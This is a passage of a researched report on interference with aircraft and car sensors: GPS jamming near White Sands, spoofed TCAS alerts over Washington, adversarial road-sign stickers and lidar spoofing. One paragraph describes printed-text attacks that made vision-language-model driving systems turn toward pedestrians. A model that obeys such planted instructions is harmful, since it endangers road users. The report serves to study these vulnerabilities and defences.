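Meanwhile, the controller had phoned a supervisor to have the military asked to stop jamming, and had turned the King Air north to meet the approach path. The supervisor contacted the military at about 00:05. The ADS-B reports returned to normal at 00:07:34, more than six minutes after the controller's request. By then the aircraft had flown about 20 nautical miles north, and the controller planned to turn it right to line it up with the runway.

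At 00:08, about 31 miles northeast of the airport, the crew reported "a visual on Ruidoso" and said they could "go visual". The controller cleared them for a visual approach, in which pilots steer by sight and take responsibility for avoiding the ground. The crew turned left, directly towards the airport, on a path that crossed the Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet.

At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military that the aircraft was on a visual approach and that jamming could resume. The gaps in the ADS-B data returned within about half a minute, as the King Air began its descent. It went down to about 9,400 feet, climbed about 400 feet in its last 40 seconds, and hit the mountain at 00:15, with 14 minutes of scheduled jamming left. It struck 230 feet below a radio station on the summit. All four people aboard died.

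### Jamming as a safety measure

Some GPS tests at White Sands involve spoofing, according to Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher who has taken part in tests there. He says in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) that the Army placed powerful jammers along the range's perimeter to drown out the false signals so they wouldn't mislead civilian aircraft. Humphreys thinks the King Air probably encountered this "cover jamming". The NTSB has not said what the jamming was for.

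If Humphreys is right, the Army made a reasonable choice between two hazards, because crews notice a lost signal more easily than a false one. The King Air's pilots reported the loss within two minutes of the first gaps in the ADS-B data. But noticing the loss helps only if the crew has another way to navigate.

### Five fallbacks

The case for allowing such tests near civilian traffic is that aircraft can manage without GPS. Pilots receive notices and training, controllers can direct them, ground-based radio aids still work, and pilots can look out of the window. After the crash, the US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a bulletin for government flight crews, recommended much the same fallbacks. All five safeguards were weaker that night than they looked, and jamming was only part of the reason.

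The notice gave the centre of the affected area as coded coordinates. According to *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the crew had less than an hour for all planning and inspections, and it is unclear whether they knew about the jamming before take-off. *GPS Jamming, Stop Buzzer, and the Crash Near Sierra Blanca* (2026), from the accident blog Fear of Landing, notes that briefings can run to 50 or 100 pages, most of it trivial.

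Training suffers because GPS is so reliable. Humphreys warned in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Military GPS Interference Disrupts Airline Flights* (2021) that people are bad at staying vigilant for something that fails 0.01% of the time. The pilot requested a GPS approach just after reporting the loss of GPS, perhaps out of habit or in the hope that the signal would return. The NTSB has not yet published anything on how the crew had trained for losing GPS.

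Jamming directly reduced the help controllers could give. Three other crews reported losing GPS while the same controller was handling the King Air, and one of them had trouble identifying a ground beacon and needed extra help. If the King Air had lost GPS because of a loose antenna cable, the controller would have had one aircraft to help instead of four. A reader of Fear of Landing argued that the crew would have hit the mountain in that case too, and that may be right.

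The "stop buzzer" procedure for halting the tests also depends on a chain of phone calls. Fear of Landing collected controllers' reports from a voluntary American safety database, including a 2021 complaint that refusals were common at Albuquerque. In a 2024 case, a manager let the jamming continue because aircraft had other ways to navigate. White Sands has said that its range control never denied or ignored a request. Both accounts can be true if managers stop requests before they reach the range. Voluntary complaints can't show how often this happens, and on 14 May the request did get through, though slowly.

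The instrument landing system should have been the strongest fallback, since it doesn't use GPS. But the airport's procedures forbade both instrument approaches without a local altimeter setting, and the weather station that normally broadcast one was broken, for reasons unrelated to the jamming. An altimeter works from air pressure, so it needs the local value to show the right height. The NTSB's account of the radio calls doesn't mention anyone warning the crew that the approaches were unavailable. AOPA notes that the pilots may have intended from the start to land visually or divert.

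The crew's remaining safeguard was eyesight. The clear air let them see distant lights, but an unlit mountain can be invisible on a moonless night. At 12,600 feet they were well above the ridge and could have seen lights beyond it without seeing the ridge. In 2025 an airline crew approaching Albuquerque lost both GPS units and, as a result, the enhanced ground proximity warning system. The pilot who reported it refused to make a night visual approach among mountains without terrain warnings, and the crew landed using the ground-based system. The NTSB has not said whether the King Air had such a warning system or, if so, what it was showing.

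The fallbacks were not independent. The jamming disabled GPS, added to the controller's work and may have removed terrain information. The weather station was also out of service, which ruled out the main alternative.

### How far the jamming explains the crash

The preliminary report assigns no cause. The NTSB was still investigating in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The curious case of the New Mexico plane crash*. The agency had published no later finding by 23 August, and Newsday (2026) reported that the final report was due in 2027.

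The headline of King (2026), *Civilian Medevac Crash Likely Caused By Military GPS Jamming Exercise*, gives a conclusion that investigators had not reached. New Mexico's members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon that the crash would very likely not have happened without the jamming. Their claim is more careful, since an event can be necessary for an accident without being its main cause. The broken weather station might also have been necessary for the crash without being its main cause.

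Experienced pilots object that aircraft flew safely for decades before GPS. "The loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane," John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told Newsday. Cox also asked why a crew who could see the runway would fly into a mountain. The crew reported seeing "Ruidoso", which could mean the town or the airport, and they could have seen either without seeing the dark ridge in front of it. Still, Cox is right that losing GPS doesn't by itself cause a crash. The pilots had headings from a controller but chose to fly a visual approach instead.

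The best-supported link between the jamming and the crash is the aircraft's position. The crew asked for headings because they had lost GPS, and those headings took them north, where the direct line to the airport crossed the mountains. Without the jamming, they would probably have approached by a different route. But the controller's planned right turns would have taken them back to the approach path, so the detour alone did not make the crash inevitable.

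Until investigators establish what the cockpit instruments showed after 00:10, nobody can say whether leaving the jammers off would have saved the flight. A working map display or terrain warning might have alerted the crew during the last five minutes. But a separate tracking device on board recorded GPS positions throughout the flight, so the jamming did not disable every receiver on the aircraft.

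### Flight 8243

Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, an Embraer 190 with 67 people aboard, left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024. Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. Azerbaijan's transport ministry said that the aircraft was in full working order but lost GPS over Russia, and that two landing attempts failed because of bad weather (Kun.uz, *Azerbaijan responds to Kazakhstan’s report on the AZAL plane crash*, 2025). Near Grozny, external objects struck the aircraft twice in quick succession, according to Kazakhstan's preliminary investigation, reported by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). The pilots, who at first suspected a bird strike, diverted across the Caspian Sea with failing controls. The aircraft crashed near Aktau, killing 38 people.

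Kazakhstan leads the official investigation because the crash happened on its territory. Its preliminary report described holes in the tail, left engine and left wing, according to JAMnews' *Crashed AZAL plane was fully operational prior to Grozny*. The damage drained the hydraulic systems, which move the control surfaces. A later examination found that iron alloy fragments had pierced a hydraulic pipe, according to Report.az's *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny*.

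In December 2025 the investigators concluded that the damage "was presumably caused by the impact of warhead elements", as quoted in OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. They could not establish where the warhead came from and had not yet issued their final report. Vladimir Putin had acknowledged two months earlier that a Russian missile damaged the aircraft. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan jointly attributed the crash to an unintentional air defence strike.

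The crew kept the aircraft under control without GPS until the fragments hit it and punctured hydraulic piping, so jamming could have caused the deaths only by leading someone to fire. RNTF's *38 Killed by GPS Jamming* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, argues that jamming disabled the airliner's ADS-B broadcasts and so prevented Russian forces from identifying it as friendly.

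This is possible, but only if the missile crew relied on ADS-B, had no adequate substitute, and would have held fire if they had received it. The official findings published so far establish none of these conditions. Airliners also carry transponders that answer radar signals without using GPS, although it is unclear what information reached the crew.

MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025) summarises leaked material that offers a different explanation. An anonymous letter to an Azerbaijani news site described faulty communications equipment and an order to fire. Nobody has verified the letter. If it is accurate, the order and the faulty equipment could explain the launch even if the missing ADS-B signal played no part.

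The jamming and the missile were also both part of the defence against drones. GPS would tend to fail shortly before such a strike even if the failure did not contribute to it, so the order of events is weak evidence that the failure caused the strike. The same pattern makes lost GPS a useful warning. Meduza (2025) reported that Kazakhstan's investigators recommended that airlines assess the risk of flying where GPS losses occur, which is sensible whether or not jamming confused the missile crew.

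The number of deaths from jamming therefore depends heavily on which deaths are counted. It is 42 if every death on these two flights is included, and zero if only deaths that official investigators have attributed to jamming are included. The zero could change when the final reports appear, but 42 would still be misleading because it means counting a missile strike as a navigation accident.

### Interference without a target

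There is no evidence that anyone aimed the jamming at either aircraft. At White Sands, if Humphreys is right, the jammers were there partly to protect civilian flights. The false collision alerts over Washington in March 2025 also came from a friendly source. A threat model that lists only people who want to harm an aircraft would leave out all of these transmitters, and so would miss the risk that an air ambulance loses GPS even though nobody wants to attack it.

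At White Sands, at least, the military had published the hours and area of the jamming in advance. An operator could have assumed that everything on board that depends on GPS would fail in that area during those hours, and decided before take-off whether to send a crew into the mountains on a moonless night, to an airport with no working weather station.

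## False collision alerts over Washington in March 2025

Unlike pilots near White Sands, who could have read about the jamming beforehand, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, on the morning of 1 March 2025 had no warning that false signals would reach them. Their collision avoidance systems issued alerts to descend, away from aircraft that nobody could see. A month earlier, an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing all 67 people aboard.

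Members of Congress say that the FAA traced the false alerts to Secret Service equipment. In *Unknown Target*, a paper for a February 2026 security conference, Longo, Ratto and colleagues find the data consistent with a deliberate attack. Their finding conflicts less with the FAA's reported explanation than it seems to.

### How aircraft detect each other

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is the last safeguard when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It sends out radio queries, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply automatically with their altitude. TCAS calculates their distance by timing the replies, so it doesn't need GPS. A directional antenna gives a bearing that can be wrong by up to 27 degrees. The computer repeats its calculations every second to measure how fast the gap is closing.

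TCAS gives two levels of alert. Wise (2025), in the New York magazine article *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?*, reports that a traffic advisory comes when a collision is possible within 20 to 48 seconds and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory comes at 15 to 35 seconds and instructs the pilots to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. The TCAS units coordinate complementary manoeuvres if both aircraft have one, but TCAS selects a manoeuvre without coordination if the other aircraft has only an older transponder.

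Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even when a controller has told them to do the opposite. A 2002 collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows why. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while their TCAS was instructing them to climb. They descended, and so did a cargo jet whose pilots were following their own TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

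### Why the designers trusted the replies

Engineers call this cooperative surveillance because it works only if the other aircraft answers. It also relies on the replies being honest. They are unencrypted and unauthenticated, so nothing in them proves who sent them. Berges, Shivakumar and colleagues (2020) write in *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* that TCAS "implicitly trusts" that a reply comes from a real aircraft, which will move as aircraft do.

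Assuming that transponder replies were genuine was reasonable for preventing accidents. When TCAS entered service, imitating a transponder took specialised equipment, and hardly anyone had a reason to try. A false aircraft usually causes an unnecessary manoeuvre, whereas failing to detect a real one can kill hundreds of people. If TCAS had rejected every reply it couldn't verify, it would have missed the older aircraft that it most needed to detect. Authentication is still difficult to introduce because old and new equipment will be in use together for years.

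According to the FAA, TCAS has been mandatory in American airspace since 1994 for turbine-engined civil aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats. Wise notes that no American airliner was in a mid-air collision between TCAS's introduction in the early 1990s and January 2025. Controllers and pilots share the credit for this impressive record. In the January collision, TCAS called out "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact. It gave no further spoken warnings because designers had silenced them below 900 feet to avoid distracting crews during landing.

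Engineers have kept improving the system from experience. Version 7.1 is better than its predecessor at handling cases in which one aircraft chases another vertically, and it replaced the confusing instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", according to the FAA's introductory booklet. Evaluators used the same safety simulation for the successor system, ACAS X, as for version 7.1, according to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Engineers learned a lot about accidents from near misses and collisions, but until recently they had no comparable incidents to learn from about attackers.

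### Three hours on the approach

Longo, Ratto and colleagues reconstructed the morning from recordings of radio traffic and from the data that aircraft broadcast publicly. The alerts lasted from 6:09 to 9:10 local time. The recordings show ten affected aircraft, eight of which reported resolution advisories and two only traffic advisories. An aircraft following a resolution advisory also broadcasts a description of the threat, and the eight sent 110 of these messages. Three crews abandoned their landings and went around.

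The intruder's reported altitude was oddly consistent. It was 2,300 feet in 106 of the messages and 2,500 feet in the other four, which all came from one aircraft and probably differed because of transmission errors. The intruder's median distance was 370 metres. One crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). But no pilot reported seeing it, although the weather was clear enough for visual approaches, and the tower had nothing on radar.

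OPSGROUP lists reflections from the ground, software faults and accidental radio interference as possible causes of false alerts. But a coincidence of unrelated faults is very unlikely to explain the Washington alerts. *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, Hoag and Sirigu's analysis for the aircraft-tracking company Aireon, reports fewer than three resolution advisories in a normal month in that area. If they occurred independently at a rate of three a month, the chance of eight or more in one day would be less than one in a trillion. Hoag and Sirigu also ruled out the common error in which TCAS mistakes an aircraft's own signals for another aircraft.

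Counts of the affected flights vary. The congressional letter gives ten resolution advisories, but that total covers the whole first week of March and includes Coast Guard aircraft. Wise reports another batch of alerts five days after the first, so eight on 1 March and ten in the week could both be right. Press reports of "at least a dozen" flights may include some that received only traffic advisories. Longo, Ratto and colleagues quote a pilot from an eleventh flight that is missing from their list of ten.

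OPSGROUP says that all the crews followed the procedure correctly and that no aircraft came too close to another, but Giacomo Longo, the lead researcher, told Wise that one crew ignored a resolution advisory.

### What the government has said

Senator Ted Cruz gave the first official explanation at a hearing on 27 March. He said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone technology in the radio band that TCAS uses, although the FAA had warned them not to. Chris Rocheleau, the FAA's acting head, confirmed this account, FlightGlobal reported. Cruz also said the agencies had caused the alerts "inadvertently", according to Fortune (2025).

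Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025), senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives, gave more detail in a letter of 14 April, based largely on an FAA briefing. The FAA had analysed radio signals and traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. It had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands. According to the letter, the Secret Service operated the equipment outside those limits and did not notify the FAA. Larsen and Thompson asked which system the Secret Service had used, and whether it had been testing the system or responding to a possible drone.

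The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day, and a Navy official told Wise that the Navy was not involved. Both statements are compatible with the FAA's account, because the Secret Service could have been using the equipment rather than testing it, or testing something other than a drone system, and the Navy might only have owned the site. An unnamed government source told Wise that the Secret Service had been testing equipment at the Naval Observatory, where the vice-president lives, but did not know what the equipment was for.

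The official position had barely changed by February 2026. *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, a Reuters report (Shepardson, 2026), repeats the Secret Service's denial and an earlier FAA statement that it had found and corrected the source, with "no further issues". If the alerts stopped because the FAA had the equipment turned off or adjusted, the fact that they stopped is better evidence of the cause than any reconstruction from public data. But the FAA has described its findings only in briefings and short statements, so outsiders cannot check the measurements.

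### What the radio data can distinguish

The public data are good evidence against a fault on board. The affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021, so they are unlikely to have all developed the same fault on the same morning. The data also make a real intruder improbable. No fixed point fits all the reported distances, so if they were true, the intruder must have moved along with each airliner in turn. A conventional aircraft that close would have been visible. A drone might have escaped notice, but it would have had to keep pace at about 290 kilometres an hour and return to the same altitude each time.

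Longo, Ratto and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that a transmitter on the ground appeared closer than it was. They produced the effect in a shielded enclosure, and a certified avionics tester accepted their false replies. The experiment shows that this explanation is physically possible, but it gives no evidence about who was transmitting in Washington.

In places the paper goes further and states that a cyberattack on TCAS "has already occurred", which is a firmer conclusion than its data support. It also accepts that the source could have been a government counter-drone system, which might create false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. The 110 messages contain no information about the sender's purpose, so they could have come from an attacker or from a careless Secret Service team.

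The data show a steady series of plausible replies, all with the same altitude. Ordinary interference from a powerful transmitter would be more likely to drown out replies than to create such a series, so Cruz's statement that the equipment shared a band with TCAS doesn't fully explain the alerts. Ryan Gerdes, who studies TCAS security at Virginia Tech, told Wise that drones don't generally carry TCAS, so false collision alerts would be a strange way to stop them. The equipment may have imitated a transponder for some other reason, such as testing a detector, but no official has said so.

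The distances are also inconclusive. Wise places the Naval Observatory nearly two miles, or about 3.2 kilometres, from the aircraft. A transmitter there would have had to appear roughly 2.8 kilometres closer than it was, but in the laboratory the researchers made one appear only 1.9 kilometres closer. The Secret Service may have had better equipment, the source may have been closer to the river, or Wise's distance may be too rough for this comparison.

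### Finding the source of a false aircraft

The messages that aircraft broadcast during a resolution advisory can also help locate the source of false signals. Longo, Ratto and colleagues wrote a program that starts with a thousand guesses about the transmitter's position. It compares each guess with the bearings and distances in the messages, allowing for false distances, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit. After enough messages, the guesses near the transmitter should have most of the weight. In simulations of the kind of false signal they consider most likely in Washington, the median error was 855 metres.

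For 1 March, the program's best estimate of the transmitter's location was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, the restricted airspace around the Naval Observatory. This agrees with the account from Wise's source. The researchers give P-56B a relative likelihood of 94.1%, meaning that the estimated probability density in the area is 94.1% of the density around the single best location. This is not the probability that the transmitter was in P-56B, because any place close to the best location would have a high relative likelihood, even if the program were very uncertain.

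They also report that data from just two aircraft narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres, but that region contains only 33% of the estimated probability. Their calculation uses a bell-shaped distribution, for which the area needed to contain a share κ of the probability is proportional to −ln(1 − κ). A 95% region would therefore be about 7.5 times as large, covering some 32 square kilometres.

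The simulations may also have been too easy. The researchers replaced 10% of the simulated bearings with random ones and called this rate conservative, but about a third of the real bearings from Washington were outliers. The method also assumes a single transmitter that stays in one place. When the researchers simulated moving transmitters, the median search region grew from about 5 to 155 square kilometres, so an investigator would at least notice that something was wrong. They did not simulate an attacker who adapts to mislead the program.

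Even a rough location for the transmitter would have helped on 1 March. Messages from the second aircraft arrived within 40 minutes of the first alert, and the calculation takes seconds. The alerts continued for three hours, and a source told Reuters that the FAA spent days looking for the cause. The method needs no new equipment on the aircraft, although the researchers want aircraft to broadcast more information about each alert. They caution that a location doesn't prove who was responsible, since a hostile state could place a transmitter beside a government site to cast suspicion on its occupants.

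Preventing accidental interference may be simpler than preventing deliberate interference, because the operators of government equipment aren't trying to hide from the FAA. The FAA's *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (2026) describes a week of counter-drone trials in July 2026 at a Florida test range, where FAA researchers used spectrum analysis to study how such systems would perform around airports.

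### The advisory issued 39 days earlier

Security researchers had been warning about TCAS for years. Berges and colleagues argued in 2020 that a false advisory could send an aircraft towards another, so under certain conditions an aircraft with TCAS could face a higher risk of collision than one without it. They had no real TCAS unit to test and relied on simplified software models. In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues simulated attacks on the standard code for ACAS X. They triggered a collision avoidance alert in 44% of cases, with an average altitude change of 590 feet. At lower altitudes the success rate was 79%.

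These results did not show whether anyone could do the same to real equipment, and earlier attempts had failed. In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) then produced false resolution advisories on a certified aircraft test system. They found that a transmitter could create the false aircraft from up to 4.2 kilometres away.

The researchers reported their findings to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In its advisory of 21 January 2025, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), CISA acknowledged that the flaws can be exploited in a laboratory, but described them as needing "very specific conditions" and "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting". Upgraded equipment can fix the flaw that lets an attacker disable resolution advisories, but CISA had no remedy for the one that lets an attacker create false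 aircraft.

CISA had some grounds for its judgement, since building the equipment had taken specialists years and CISA knew of no public case of anyone using it against an aircraft. But the lack of known cases was weak evidence, because the first working demonstration was only five months old. Wise also reports that crews landing at New York's JFK airport in December 2024 had received resolution advisories with no traffic in sight, though nobody has publicly established why. The statement in CISA's advisory that the flaws are "not exploitable remotely" could mislead an airline manager. In CISA's scoring, it means that an attacker can't exploit them over the internet, but the attacker can still be kilometres from the aircraft.

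If the Washington alerts were caused by an attack, CISA's forecast was wrong within six weeks. If the FAA's account is right, nobody exploited the flaw on purpose, and the forecast about attackers still stands. Even then, CISA's reassurance that the problem was unlikely to occur outside a laboratory does not hold, because false aircraft appeared in eight real cockpits, perhaps without anyone intending it. CISA would have done better to assess the difficulty of the attack separately from the likelihood that someone would want to carry it out. The difficulty can change quickly once a team has shown that an attack works, and the estimate of likelihood was mostly guesswork.

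Longo, Ratto and colleagues say that they briefed CISA on their findings and that the agency was updating the advisory. OpenCVE's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, still had the original wording after a June 2026 change to the record.

### The cost of obeying

A false aircraft on a display would be a nuisance if pilots were free to ignore it. TCAS gives an attacker more influence than that, because pilots must act on its instructions and controllers can't overrule them. The rule exists for good reasons, and a little algebra shows when it works. Let q be the probability that an advisory is genuine, C the harm from ignoring a genuine one and H the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying is the better policy when

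qC > (1 − q)H.

If C is a hundred times H, pilots should obey as long as more than about one advisory in a hundred is genuine. This condition is easily met when false alerts are accidental, because they are fairly rare and an unnecessary manoeuvre is seldom dangerous. An adversary can make the condition harder to meet. Repeated false alerts lower q, as they do for terrain warnings, and timing an alert for a moment when the manoeuvre is dangerous raises H.

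The false advisories in Washington told crews to descend, and two pilots reported being at around 1,200 feet when the instruction came. The weather was clear, so they could see the ground and judge the descent, which would have been harder in cloud. On other flights, abrupt responses to TCAS alerts have injured passengers and crew. Longo, Ratto and colleagues warn that a series of false advisories at a busy airport could overload controllers and force them to close the airspace.

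Letting pilots decide which advisories to believe would create a different danger, because they may have only 15 seconds to decide and the other aircraft may be hidden in cloud or below the nose. Longo told Wise that the crew who apparently ignored an advisory worried him more than anything else that morning. Crews can also switch TCAS to give only traffic advisories, though Berges and colleagues say pilots do this only after repeated malfunctions. That setting stops genuine instructions as well as false ones, so an attacker could disable much of the system by making it unreliable.

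At the end of March, a Delta airliner leaving Reagan National received another resolution advisory. The crew obeyed it, then asked the controller, "Was there an actual aircraft about 500 feet below us?" This time there was, because Air Force jets were on their way to a flyby at Arlington Cemetery.

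## Altered road signs and production cars

A road sign, like a transponder reply, carries no proof of its source. People obey signs anyway, and many new cars read them with a camera behind the windscreen and show the speed limit or an approaching stop sign on the dashboard. The software increasingly relies on neural networks, programs that learn to recognise objects from many labelled pictures.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often in a way a person would hardly notice, so that a neural network misreads it. Ordinary roads contain almost none, so a car could read every sign correctly for a million miles without anyone learning how it would respond to one. But a sticker that makes a network misread a sign in a laboratory may have no effect on a car, and until recently few researchers had tested this on cars.

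### From classifiers to cars

In 2017, researchers from four American universities showed that stickers on a stop sign could make software mistake it for a 45 mph speed limit sign (Schneier, 2017, *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*). The software was a classifier, a network that names the object in a picture, and no car acted on its output. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* gave success rates of 100% for stickers that resembled street art and two-thirds for imitation graffiti, but wrongly said that the researchers had "fooled the vehicles". The group formally published the work in 2018, when it also extended the work to detectors, networks that have to find the sign in a wider scene.

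Attacks on physical objects are harder than attacks on image files. An article in the AI Incident Database points out that an attacker usually can't edit the camera's output or alter the background, and that the camera records the sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches.

Many researchers made the task easier by assuming a white-box threat model, in which the attacker knows everything about the network. Most of the sign attacks listed in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) are white-box attacks. Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so an outsider would have to use a black-box transfer attack, preparing it on a public network and hoping that it also works on the car's.

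### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four production cars. They list five models, the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson, without saying which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

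All three were hiding attacks, which use stickers to keep the software from detecting a real sign. The researchers prepared each attack on two public networks, giving six altered signs for each function and a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver would need it.

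The cars recognised every unaltered sign and, in 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign. In the other two, a stop sign did not appear on one car's display in any of the three passes. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfers between networks. The published rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The two successes came from methods with published transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, while the method with a published rate of 89.8% failed against every car.

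The 6.67% figure is an average over combinations that always worked and combinations that never did. An attacker who rents the vulnerable model can find out which stickers work on it before using them on a public road. Driving past unaltered signs would not have revealed which model was vulnerable, because it read them as well as the other models did.

Three passes give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. By the formula behind the rule of three, an attack that fails on all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that works on all three could have a true rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues think a few more passes would be unlikely to change the results, because the camera has many chances to detect a sign on each pass. That is plausible, and they also had a practical reason to stop. Thirty passes per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and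 the light would have changed in that time.

Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in America in 2023 is harder to defend. It counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. They also didn't adjust the stickers after seeing how the cars responded.

UC Irvine (2025) announced in a press release that stickers on stop or speed limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. In the car tests, no sticker hid a speed limit sign from any car, and a person drove throughout.

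### Signs that stay in memory

Part of the gap between the results on networks and on cars may come from a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once the car's software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car passes that point, even if the sign is no longer in the camera's view. The researchers showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory every time. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

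This memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose that the car's approach consists of m intervals, each long enough for the software to detect and store a sign, and that an attack succeeds in each interval with probability f. If the intervals are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding: fᵐ

faking: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

The attacker has to hide the sign in every interval but has to fake one only once. If f is 50% and there are five intervals, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. Most earlier studies averaged the success rate over individual video frames, which would give 50% for both.

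Success also varies with distance. When Wang and colleagues gave the 2018 sticker method full knowledge of the target network, it hid a stop sign in practically every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. It averaged 57%, but a car that remembers signs would probably detect this one at close range, so the estimated success rate over the car's whole approach was under 7%. Accounting for memory also lowered the other two methods' rates, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%.

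The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between attacks. One research team had published both a hiding attack and a faking attack. In the white-box setting, hiding looked about three times as effective as faking when measured frame by frame. When the measure accounted for memory, the estimates were 45% for hiding and 88% for faking.

However, memory can't fully explain why the altered signs failed on the roof. The only car without memory resisted all six altered stop signs, and the vulnerable car had memory. Differences between the public networks and the manufacturers' own networks may matter at least as much.

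The formula also assumes independence, which is as doubtful here as it was for two satellite receivers receiving the same false signal. Every frame of an approach shows the same network the same sticker in similar light, so successes will tend to cluster. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent makes hiding look harder than it is and faking look easier.

The low test speed probably also helped the cars detect the signs. At 5 mph a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. The software therefore had roughly six times as long to detect the sign at least once, and a hiding attack that failed on the roof might work better on a road.

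### Signs that aren't there

Later work on production cars supports the prediction that faking is easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, achieved a 97% success rate against systems from two leading brands. They tested each arrangement in ten passes and cleared the system's memory between passes. The displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing when the car had passed only a disguised pattern.

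These tests again measured the car's display, not its driving. Ma and colleagues studied braking in a simulator, using a different sign. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the false signs from earlier studies, which the software detected too late. This is reasonable evidence that detection range matters, but nobody showed a production car braking for one of these patterns.

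People were harder to fool than the cars. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought the disguised patterns contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the patterns looked like something they might see in daily life, so a passer-by could well report one.

Attackers have other ways to hide the alteration in the dark. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) tested patches that take effect only under a car's headlights. The attacks succeeded at least 93.4% of the time from 35 metres in moving tests and at least 60% of the time against commercial sign-reading systems. Special filters on the sign stopped at least 75% of attacks that used one type of reflective material. Yuan et al. (2025), in *The Fluorescent Veil*, reported a 98.31% success rate in low light for a fluorescent alteration, but that figure measures how often signs were misread, not how a vehicle reacted.

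Printed instructions can mislead some experimental driving systems that use vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. In simulated driving, these attacks by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz succeeded about 82% of the time, according to heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*. The Decoder reported a rate of over 87% on a small robotic vehicle. A sign telling the simulated car to turn left could make it turn even though the model had recognised the pedestrians crossing the road, so better recognition alone would not have fixed the problem. According to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, this isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

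### False returns from lidar

Driverless cars often carry lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker can try to make a real object disappear from the measurements or add a phantom one. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran the most realistic road tests so far, reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a roadside device that could target it from 110 metres away.

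At 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers use 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, which leaves out reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian there would probably stop too late. They made four runs at each speed, with the pedestrian standing two metres outside the lane. Driving software did not control the car, so these runs tested only the sensor and the detector.

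A second lidar had a feature that helps it distinguish its own pulses from others. At 60 km/h, the attack still succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, but its success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure overstates the attack's effect, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range without an attack.

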